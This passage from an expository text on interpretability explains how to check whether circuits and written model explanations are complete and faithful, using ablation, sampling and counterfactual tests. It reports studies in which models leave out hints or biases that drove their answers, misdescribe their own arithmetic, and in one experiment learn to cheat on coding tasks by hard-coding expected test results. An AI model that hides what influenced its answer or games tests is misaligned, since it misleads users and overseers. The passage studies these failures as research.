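When *q* is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever *b* is, so ablating the backup or changing it slightly has no effect, just as with the useless component. When *q* is 0, the bracket equals *b*, so ablating the backup removes *w*, while ablating the useless component still does nothing. Conditional co-ablation can therefore distinguish the two.

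Gong and colleagues also prove that the change in a candidate's effect includes all its interactions with the main set. If the main set has three heads, a candidate has seven possible interactions: one with each head, one with each pair, and one with all three. The method measures their total without testing each one separately, but interactions in opposite directions can cancel out.

They tested the method on GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as the main set and the eight known backups as the target. The score below is the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup.

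| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best method that uses only the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of the effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Even at 0.941, about eight of the 133 non-backups rank above each backup on average, so the top of the list needs checking. The test may also favour the method slightly, because Wang and colleagues identified these backups by removing the same three name movers.

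The ranking depends heavily on the main set, so an analyst who starts with the wrong components is unlikely to find the right backups. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for ones that matched the name movers in depth and in the damage they caused. When each of the 16 best matches served as the main set, the average score for finding the backups fell to 0.40, worse than chance.

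The method's chief limitation is that the analyst must supply the main set. GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads, and at about three seconds each, testing them all would take more than two weeks. The set must also be large enough. If twenty pathways were interchangeable, removing one as the main set would leave nineteen working, so none of them would become more important. The analyst would have to include nineteen in the main set to reveal the last.

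The method needs little compute for a single main set. Scoring *n* candidates takes 2*n* + 2 runs over the prompts, or 284 for the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small. With 48 prompts on one graphics processor, this took 5.7 seconds. Scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes.

Gong and colleagues then checked whether the top eight heads filled the gap in the circuit. They removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full model, and compared how far the logit difference fell in each. The difference between the two drops, a measure of incompleteness, was 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.30 for the published circuit and 0.24 for the circuit without backups plus the top eight heads.

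Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal did even better, with an incompleteness of 0.18. But ablating those heads along with the name movers changed the model's predictions in a way that less closely resembled the effect of ablating the known backups. A circuit can therefore match the network's response to one removal without containing the components that caused that response.

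Evidence from other settings is positive but weaker. Across twelve tests of four kinds of mechanism, the scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads completed a circuit better than adding random heads, and in five of the eight it also worked better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads.

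The score measures the growth of a squared effect, not a contribution share, so an analyst shouldn't compare it directly with a 5% cutoff. It is better for choosing candidates. The analyst can then remove the main set, ablate the leading candidates together and apply the cutoff to the loss.

### Four checks on the remainder

However carefully an analyst groups the pathways, an explanation will leave some out. Four checks can show whether this remainder contains something important.

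| Check | Cost | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the whole remainder | One run per prompt, plus one for each omitted component to measure separate effects | A large joint effect, or one far from the sum of the separate effects |
| Ablate random subsets | One run for each subset | The upper limit on a missed effect stays above the cutoff |
| Remove the same parts from the circuit and the network | Two runs per prompt for each set of parts | The circuit and the network respond differently |
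| Ablate circuits for other tasks | One measurement for each pair of tasks, after finding every circuit | Other tasks' circuits do as much damage as the task's own |

### Ablating the whole remainder

The simplest check is to ablate together everything the explanation omits. In the worked example, an explanation that mentions only R omits P and Q. Their separate effects add up to 0, but their joint effect is 6, which shows that the omitted part contains redundant pathways.

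If the joint effect and the sum are both large, the remainder probably consists of many small pathways that add up, and the analyst should lower the cutoff or report their total effect. If the joint effect is much smaller than the sum, some pathways may act in series, in which case the sum counts the same influence twice.

Ablating all the omitted pathways together can have little effect even if some of them are important. One may add 5 to the output while another subtracts 5. Ablating the pathways that raise the output separately from those that lower it would reveal both. An omitted pathway may also duplicate one that the explanation mentions. If P and Q are redundant and the explanation mentions only P, ablating the omitted pathways has no effect because P still works.

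A large effect can also be misleading, because ablating hundreds of components may damage the network in ways that have little to do with the behaviour. A useful control is to ablate random sets of the same size and mix of components and see whether doing so causes as much harm.

### Sampling for a missed component

If gradient estimates determined which components went into the explanation, one with a large true effect may have been missed. Kramár and colleagues provide a way to limit the size of such a miss as part of AtP*, their improved version of attribution patching:

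1. Set aside the components with the largest estimates, such as the top 1,024, for individual measurement.
2. Choose a random subset of the rest, giving each component the same probability *p* of inclusion, and patch the whole subset at once.
3. Repeat this many times. For each component, take the average effect of the subsets that contain it and subtract the average effect of those that don't.
4. Use a statistical test to find the smallest effect size θ that the data can rule out for every component at the chosen level of confidence.

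If subsets with a component change the answer by 0.9 on average and those without it by 0.6, its estimated effect is 0.3. The final result is a statement such as "with 99% confidence, no missed component has an effect above θ". The analyst can accept the list if θ is below the cutoff, measured in the same units.

Each run provides evidence about every component in the remainder, which makes the check practical for large models. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position, far too many to patch one at a time. When the analyst wants averages over many prompts, the check can also take much less computation than measuring the top 1,024 components individually on every prompt.

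In a failing example from Kramár and colleagues, the method had missed a fairly large component, and the limit soon settled near that component's true effect. In a passing example, the method had missed no large component, and the limit kept falling as they drew more samples. If the limit stops falling while it is still above the cutoff, an analyst should look for a missed component.

The check assumes that effects roughly add up, so it sets a limit on the effect of single components, not groups. P has no effect by itself, but a random subset that contains P may also contain Q, which raises P's estimate to 6*p*. If *p* is 10%, the estimate is 0.6, which might be enough to notice. With twenty interchangeable pathways, a subset has an effect only if it contains all twenty. Each pathway's estimate is then 6*p*¹⁹, or about 0.00001 even when *p* is 50%. The analyst could report a very low limit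 while omitting 60% of the output.

### The completeness test in practice

Wang and colleagues' completeness test can detect redundancy between the explanation and the rest of the network. Suppose the circuit contains P and R but not Q. When P is removed from both, the circuit outputs 4 while the full network still outputs 10 because Q is working, and this gap of 6 shows that the circuit is missing a pathway.

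The direction of the gap helps identify what is missing. If the network does better than the circuit after the removal, the circuit probably lacks a redundant pathway or a backup. If the circuit does better, it probably lacks something that opposes the answer.

Only a step-by-step search exposed a serious gap in the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found. The search usually removed sets of heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't explain why removing these sets had such a large effect.

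They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup or negative heads. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that this circuit was incomplete, because the full model then did much better than the circuit. The step-by-step search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. The 26-head circuit therefore does better than the simpler one on the easier tests, but the hardest test shows that it is still far from complete.

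Random subsets are a poor way to find large redundant groups. Suppose a circuit contains ten of twenty interchangeable pathways. The gap appears only when the analyst removes all ten, and a random subset that includes each pathway with probability one half will contain all ten once in 1,024 attempts on average. Removing whole classes of components is more likely to work, because interchangeable components usually have the same function.

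Testing every subset of 26 heads would take 67 million comparisons. A search that tries each remaining head at every step needs at most 351, but it can miss the worst set, so a small gap means only that the search found no serious problem.

### Whether the circuit is specific to the behaviour

A circuit may pass all these checks because it contains components that the network needs for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, name completion and science questions. For each task, they identified the top 10% of components on each of 1,000 prompts, and kept the components that were in the top 10% on at least half the prompts. They then compared the accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit with the average accuracy lost by ablating the other five tasks'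 circuits.

| Units | Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit | Typical share of one prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | 0.7–5.4 percentage points | 78–89% |
| Individual neurons | 27–29 percentage points | 4–5% |

The ranges cover two methods of estimating contributions. Ablating circuits made of heads and MLPs usually did more damage than ablating random sets of the same size and type, so the circuits contained important components. But ablating another task's circuit often did nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, though few of the same neurons recurred across prompts. One exception was name completion, where ablating the task's own neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

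Shared components explain most of the lack of specificity. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. One of the three shared heads attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text. In some comparisons, the choice of method affected the circuit more than the task did. On average, the circuits two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the circuits one method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

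For six tasks, the full comparison takes 36 measurements per model, plus the random controls and the work of finding six circuits. An analyst with a single circuit could start by checking whether ablating it harms one or two unrelated tasks as much as its own.

An explanation can fail this test and still be faithful. A network may use the same MLP for addition and for completing names, and an explanation should mention that MLP if its share passes the cutoff. It should also mention that the network uses the MLP for other tasks. Otherwise, readers might think the MLP is the part that distinguishes "Mary" from "John", or disable it to change one behaviour and damage several others.

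## Applying a threshold to explanations written in words

People who ask a language model to explain an answer usually get a few sentences of text. A contribution threshold can apply to text as well as to circuits, but written explanations rarely refer to internal components such as attention heads, so researchers usually test them by altering the prompt. They add, remove or change a piece of information, measure how the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions that information.

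### The counterfactual test

Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced the counterfactual test in 2023. It inserts a random adjective or adverb into a question and runs the model again. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted word, the test counts the explanation as unfaithful. The explanation doesn't have to mention an inserted word that leaves the answer unchanged.

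The cutoff here is a change in the model's top answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that, under this cutoff, an explanation may have to mention a trivial factor but be allowed to omit a large one. A word that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% changes the top answer, while a word that raises it from 1% to 49% may not. They also note that an explanation can pass every time by repeating the whole question, including any word the tester inserted, without showing readers which words mattered.

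This weakness affected real results. Siegel and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B on common-sense questions and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its explanations omitted 24% of the answer-changing words on the common-sense questions and 29% on the other task, which makes the common-sense explanations look more faithful. But they tended to repeat much of the question, and mentioned influential words hardly more often than irrelevant ones.

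### Correlating mentions with impact

A better test also checks whether explanations leave out the words that didn't matter. For each inserted word *i*, let *m*ᵢ be 1 if the explanation mentions it and 0 if not, and let *f*ᵢ be 1 if the top answer changed and 0 if not. The word's impact, *d*ᵢ, is the total shift in the model's probabilities:

> *d* = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|

Here *P*(*y*) and *Q*(*y*) are the probabilities of answer *y* before and after the insertion, and the sum covers all possible answers. The impact ranges from 0 to 1.

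| Test | Formula |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual test | Σ *m*ᵢ*f*ᵢ / Σ *f*ᵢ |
| Correlational counterfactual test (CCT) | corr(*m*, *d*) |
| phi-CCT | corr(*m*, *f*) |

The function corr is the ordinary Pearson correlation:

> corr(*a*, *b*) = Σ(*a*ᵢ − ā)(*b*ᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(*a*ᵢ − ā)² · Σ(*b*ᵢ − b̄)²)

The bars mark averages over all the inserted words. Explanations whose mentions are unrelated to impact get a correlation of about 0. On the CCT, Llama 2 70B scored 0.08 on the common-sense questions and 0.41 on the sentence pairs, which reverses their order on the counterfactual test.

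The CCT has an implicit cutoff. Siegel and colleagues note that the score is highest when explanations mention exactly the words whose impact exceeds some threshold, and that this threshold depends on the other impacts in the test. Suppose five inserted words have impacts of 0, 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.9. Mentioning only the last word gives a correlation of 0.94, and mentioning the last two lowers it to 0.84. If the largest impact is 0.4 instead of 0.9, mentioning only that word gives 0.75, and mentioning the last two gives 0.98. Whether the explanation should mention the word with an impact of 0.3 therefore depends on which other words the tester happened to insert.

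*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) introduces the phi-CCT, which replaces the size of the impact with the old cutoff, whether the top answer changes. Testers can therefore use it on models whose owners don't release probabilities. In the paper's experiments, it still accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT scores, compared with 9% for the original counterfactual test.

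### Scoring several levels of detail

Correlation also tends to favour short explanations. In the invented example below, concise explanations mention 60% of the words that changed the answer and 10% of the others, while comprehensive ones mention 90% and 40%.

| Explanations | phi-CCT if 10 words in 100 change the answer | phi-CCT if 50 in 100 do |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Comprehensive | 0.30 | 0.52 |

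The two styles tie when half of the insertions change the answer. When few do, as is usually the case in real tests, the irrelevant words greatly outnumber the influential ones, so needless mentions lower the correlation more. On one of the three datasets in the 2025 study, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

To avoid this bias, Siegel and colleagues propose a score called F-AUROC, which works as follows:

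1. Ask the model for explanations under five length instructions: very concise, concise, none, comprehensive and very comprehensive.
2. For each instruction, calculate the true positive rate, which is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention, and the false positive rate, which is the share of other words that they mention.
3. Plot each pair of rates as a point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. Add (0, 0) for explanations that mention nothing, (1, 1) for explanations that mention everything, and the corner (1, 0).
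4. Measure the area of the smallest convex shape that contains all the points.

The score ranges from 0.5, when mentions are unrelated to influence, to 1. In the invented example, a model that could produce only the concise explanations or only the comprehensive ones would score 0.75. A model that could produce either on request would score 0.83.

A length instruction works roughly like a cutoff, since a model that must be brief should keep only the factors with the largest effects. F-AUROC therefore rewards a model for adding factors in a sensible order as it is allowed longer explanations. Like the area scores for circuits, F-AUROC compares models but doesn't determine how much detail an explanation needs. It still treats a factor as influential only if that factor changed the top answer.

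### Seventy-five models and one grey building

Siegel and colleagues applied these tests to 75 models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. They inserted 20,000 words into each of three datasets, after filtering out the candidates that made the least natural sentences.

In one example, the text described an older man sweeping the ground while another person entered a building. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had to judge whether this implied that the man was outdoors. At first it gave a 99.8% probability to "neutral", meaning that the text doesn't settle the question. After the word "greyish" was added before "building", it gave a 93.8% probability to the answer that the man was outdoors. The impact was 0.94, but the explanation mentioned only that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. Any reasonable cutoff would require the explanation to mention "greyish".

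Within each family, larger models tended to score higher, and all the measures rose with accuracy on the tasks. F-AUROC tracked accuracy most closely. This is encouraging, but the questions were about common sense, where a capable model's real reasons probably resemble the ones people find plausible. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that the trend may not hold when a model has a reason to hide what influenced it.

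The program also scores mentions crudely. It searches for the inserted word or a variant with the same stem, so "the colour of the building" wouldn't count as a mention of "greyish". An explanation that mentioned the word only to call it irrelevant would count.

### Comparing the effects of whole concepts

Users usually care more about whether a model relied on an applicant's gender than about the effect of a stray adjective. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and skills, but never gender.

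Their measure, causal concept faithfulness, compares two numbers for each concept in a question. The causal effect is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers before and after a change to the concept. The explanation-implied effect is how often the model's explanations for the original and altered questions imply that the concept mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two numbers across concepts. A second language model lists the concepts and rewrites the questions, and a statistical model pools results from similar concepts to reduce noise.

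This method needs no single cutoff, because it compares how strongly each factor affects the answer with how often explanations mention it. But explanations can still leave out something important even when the correlation is good. In one question, a rich man checked an oven and a low-income man asked for help with measurements at a bake sale, and the model had to say which was "generally incompetent".

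| Concept | Effect on GPT-3.5 | Cited by GPT-3.5 | Effect on GPT-4o | Cited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

GPT-3.5 scores 0.72 although its explanations almost never cite wealth, the second-largest influence. Wealth makes up 41% of the total of the three effects, though this is only a rough guide because divergences don't simply add up. A contribution threshold of 5%, or even 40%, would require the explanation to mention wealth. Correlation also doesn't depend on the overall rate of citation, so the score would be the same if explanations cited every concept a tenth as often.

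The individual effects are more informative than the score. Both GPT models nearly always answered that question with "undetermined", and their explanations cited its ambiguity. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, which left the question at least as ambiguous, both models often picked the man who asked for help. Their original answers evidently depended on the mention of wealth, perhaps because of safety training, but the explanations did not mention this.

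On 30 such questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that this order could easily be wrong. On 30 medical exam questions, scores were lower, between 0.30 and 0.50. In one case about a patient with an eating disorder, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned the vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

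### Whether an omitted hint makes an explanation unfaithful

Another common test adds a hint to the prompt, such as a claim that an expert favours answer A. If the model switches to that answer, its reasoning must mention the hint to pass. Researchers often apply this test to a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, cite a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They conclude that a chain of thought isn't a sufficient explanation without further checks.

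Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied to an earlier version of that paper. They argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful, because any short account must leave things out and an omission doesn't show that the rest is wrong. Their tests of three small models reproduced the usual result: when a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought didn't mention it. They then looked for signs that these chains were still connected to the model's reasoning.

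First, they sampled more explanations. If a model produces *n* responses that follow the hint, and *c* of them mention it, the chance that a random selection of *k* includes at least one mention is

> faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this reached nearly 0.9 within 16 samples for Google's gemma-3-4b-it, but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata, or was a black square next to the suggested answer, extra samples made little difference for any of the three. A larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, improved with all three kinds of hint, though most with the professor's opinion.

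A mention in another sample doesn't fix the explanation the user received. If each response has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 responses will mention it 89% of the time, but a user who reads only one still has an 87% chance of not being told about it.

Zaman and Srivastava consider a similar objection, that the measure cherry-picks the few faithful responses. They answer that the measure's steady rise with *k* is evidence of incomplete wording, and that random faithfulness would produce similar growth for every kind of hint. Neither argument is convincing. The formula can never fall as *k* increases, so a rise is guaranteed whenever some samples mention the hint and others don't. Different base rates would also produce different growth. With a 0.5% chance per response instead of 13%, the measure for 16 samples is only 8%.

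Errors in detecting mentions add to the doubt. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model as the judge, and a manual check found that 36% of the mentions it reported were real and that it missed 69% of the real ones. Taking the best of 16 samples makes false alarms more likely. If the judge wrongly reported a mention in 5% of responses, there would be a 56% chance of at least one false alarm in 16 samples. The flat results for the other hints suggest that false alarms weren't generally this common, but they could still have inflated the figure for the professor's opinion.

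The second line of evidence is stronger. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt *x* and chain of thought *c*, and let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the versions with the hint. Zaman and Srivastava measured two effects:

> direct effect = average of *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)
>
> indirect effect = average of *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

The indirect effect measures what happens when the model reads the original prompt with the reasoning it wrote under the influence of the hint. For the professor's opinion, this effect was reliably above zero in all three small models, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The written reasoning therefore influenced the answer. Leaving out the hint is no less serious in this case, because if the professor's opinion led the model to write arguments for answer A, and those arguments led it to choose A, a reader who sees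 only the arguments will be wrong about where the answer came from.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Barez and colleagues don't expect a chain of thought to describe every computation either, only all the "critical" causes, and a contribution threshold is one way to make that word precise. Under such a rule, an explanation that omits a large enough cause is unfaithful because it is incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a tester should report false statements and missing causes separately, since an explanation can be incomplete without containing anything false. They also suggest that a model may use several lines of reasoning at once, only one of which involves the hint, and describe a different one. That description would be accurate for the reasoning it covers, but if removing the hint would have substantially changed the answer, the explanation still needs to mention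 the hint.

### Training a model to disclose what changed its answer

If explanations omit large influences, developers might train models to include them. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues tried this in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. An explanation earned 1 if it mentioned an inserted word or biased hint that had changed the answer, or if it left out one that hadn't. Otherwise it earned 0. They balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the answer. A model that always mentioned the insertion, or never did, would therefore earn the reward only half the time.

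On random words, the phi-CCT rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. If the two kinds of error were equally common, a score of 0.54 would mean that mention and influence matched in 77% of cases. Cheah and colleagues also trained separate copies to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. These copies learned to detect influence fairly well (0.54 and 0.55), but their explanations still failed to mention it, so a model can learn to recognise an influence without learning to disclose it. For biased hints, the paper gives identical scores for the two kinds of training, 0.66 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen, so the results for random words are a safer basis for comparing the two kinds of training.

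The skill carried over to new datasets better than to new kinds of influence. A Llama model trained on random words scored only 0.18 on biased hints, and training on hints didn't help with random words. Training also shortened explanations, especially those that didn't mention the insertion. Shorter explanations avoid needless mentions but may leave out useful context.

Cheah and colleagues also measured influence only once, before training. They recorded which insertions changed the original model's answers and kept those labels throughout, although the model's answers may have changed during training. Some of the gain could therefore come from answers shifting to fit the labels rather than from better disclosure. *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a related study, gives some reason to think that outdated labels are less harmful than they seem. It trains models to predict how they would answer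 altered questions, and reports that a model can describe its own changed behaviour better than the fixed behaviour it was trained to describe.

### The information that the prompt still adds

Rewarding mentions requires a list of influences to test. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, avoid this by asking how much the prompt still reveals about the answer once the reasoning is known. With *P* as the prompt, *C* as the chain of thought and *A* as the answer, they call the reasoning complete if

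> *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information. It is zero if someone who has read the reasoning could predict the model's answer equally well with or without the prompt. It is 1 bit if the reasoning leaves two answers equally likely and the prompt determines which one the model gives.

This kind of completeness differs from the kind for circuits, but it also needs a cutoff, since "≈ 0" sets no limit on how much information can be missing. It can also be too easy to satisfy. If a model follows a hint and its reasoning ends with "so the answer is C", the prompt adds no information about the answer beyond what the reasoning already gives, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint. A low score therefore shows only that the text determines the answer, and the text may still leave out what caused it.

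Jia and colleagues estimate completeness in two ways. One blocks the answer from attending to the prompt and measures how far the answer's probabilities move. The other uses gradients to calculate what share of the answer's sensitivity belongs to words in the prompt. They found the first method unreliable when the model was nearly certain of its answer, so they mainly rely on the second. As a check, they compared two models on prompts where a hint had changed the answer. According to four language models used as judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54%. The gradient measure ranked the two models in the same order, although comparing only two models is a small test.

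They then changed how training updates a model, without changing the reward. In the version that worked most consistently, only the positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to the weight updates. In one experiment, they gave a small model arithmetic problems along with a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly copied the guess without mentioning it. Under the modified training, the guess appeared in the reasoning much more often. That measure counts any reasoning that contains the guessed number, even if the model reached the number by solving the problem. But the change wasn't only in the wording. When Jia and colleagues altered the number in either the prompt or the reasoning, the modified models relied less on the prompt and more on the reasoning than the ordinary model did.

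In another experiment, models learned to cheat on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected results of the visible tests. The modified training didn't stop the cheating, but it made the cheating show up in the models' reasoning far more often. A third experiment trained a model on mathematics without hints and then added wrong ones. The model followed them about as often as an ordinarily trained model did, but when it followed a hint, its reasoning reflected the hint at least implicitly about 90% of the time. This is the improvement that matters for a contribution threshold, because the hint still has a large effect and the text now usually reflects it.

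### From facts in the prompt to pathways in the network

All these tests for omissions start from the prompt, so they can show which facts an explanation must mention, but not which internal pathways. Suppose GPT-2 small could explain that it chose "Mary" because "John" had already appeared twice. Changing one "John" to another name would confirm that the repetition mattered, and the explanation would pass. It would pass whether the network detected the repetition with its duplicate token heads, its induction heads or both, and without mentioning the negative name movers.

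An explanation can mention every relevant fact and still misdescribe the method. Barez and colleagues discuss earlier research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some of the network's features did ordinary addition, while others worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That explanation includes both numbers, so no test that alters the inputs would find anything missing. Barez and colleagues say that only methods with access to the network's internals can detect shortcuts like this.

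The computation that writes an explanation may use the information that drove the answer, or it may produce a plausible story from the answer alone. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard of evidence for claims that it does use this information. The test case was a cue saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The cue made the three main models choose that option more often, by 64–68 percentage points. In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of explanations attributed the answer to the cue, and in the fourth, 6.4% did.

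The standard requires every promising result to beat a control that is as similar as possible but carries no information about which option the expert chose. The control is necessary because disturbing almost any part of a network can change its output. For example, copying activity from the answering stage into the explaining stage shifted the explanation's next-word probabilities by 0.194 on Eftekharizadeh's scale, while copying it from a run in which the expert had chosen a different option shifted them by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect came from copying in outside activity, regardless of which option the expert had chosen.

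The main test looks for a direction in the network's activity that represents the expert's choice, then erases that information or replaces it with another choice. Let θ be the effect on the explanation stage, and θ₀ the effect of the same procedure with a control direction. An effect of 1 matches the result of actually changing the cue. To pass, a result must meet three conditions:

- The 95% confidence interval for θ excludes zero.
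- The upper 95% limit of |θ₀| / |θ| is below 0.50, so that the control reproduces less than half of the effect.
- The 95% interval for θ₀ lies between −0.10 and 0.10.

The limit of 0.50 is also a chosen cutoff. Eftekharizadeh's reason is that an effect isn't specific to the cue if a direction with no information about the cue can produce half that effect. The study fixed all the limits before examining the final test data.

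| Model | Main finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | No measurable effect | Fails |
| Qwen3-8B | Effect of about 0.01% of a real change of cue | Fails |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Effect of 0.28%, but a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of it | Fails |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Effect of 0.05%, larger than both controls | Passes for replacing the information, not for erasing it |

In Llama-3.2-3B, the direction could predict the differences between cues almost perfectly, and it had a larger effect than random directions of a similar shape. Only the control with scrambled labels showed that most of the effect wasn't specific to the cue. The one pass, in Llama-3.2-1B, is also doubtful because the edits along the cue direction were about 3 times as large as those for one control and 12 times as large as those for the other, which could explain the larger effect.

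All four effects are also far too small to meet a 5% contribution threshold. But each edit changed only one direction at one position in the text, so the whole network might contribute more than these figures show. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats a failure as "not established" rather than as proof that the explanations don't depend on the cue. They may depend on it through another position, several positions at once, or a form of representation that the edits couldn't reach.
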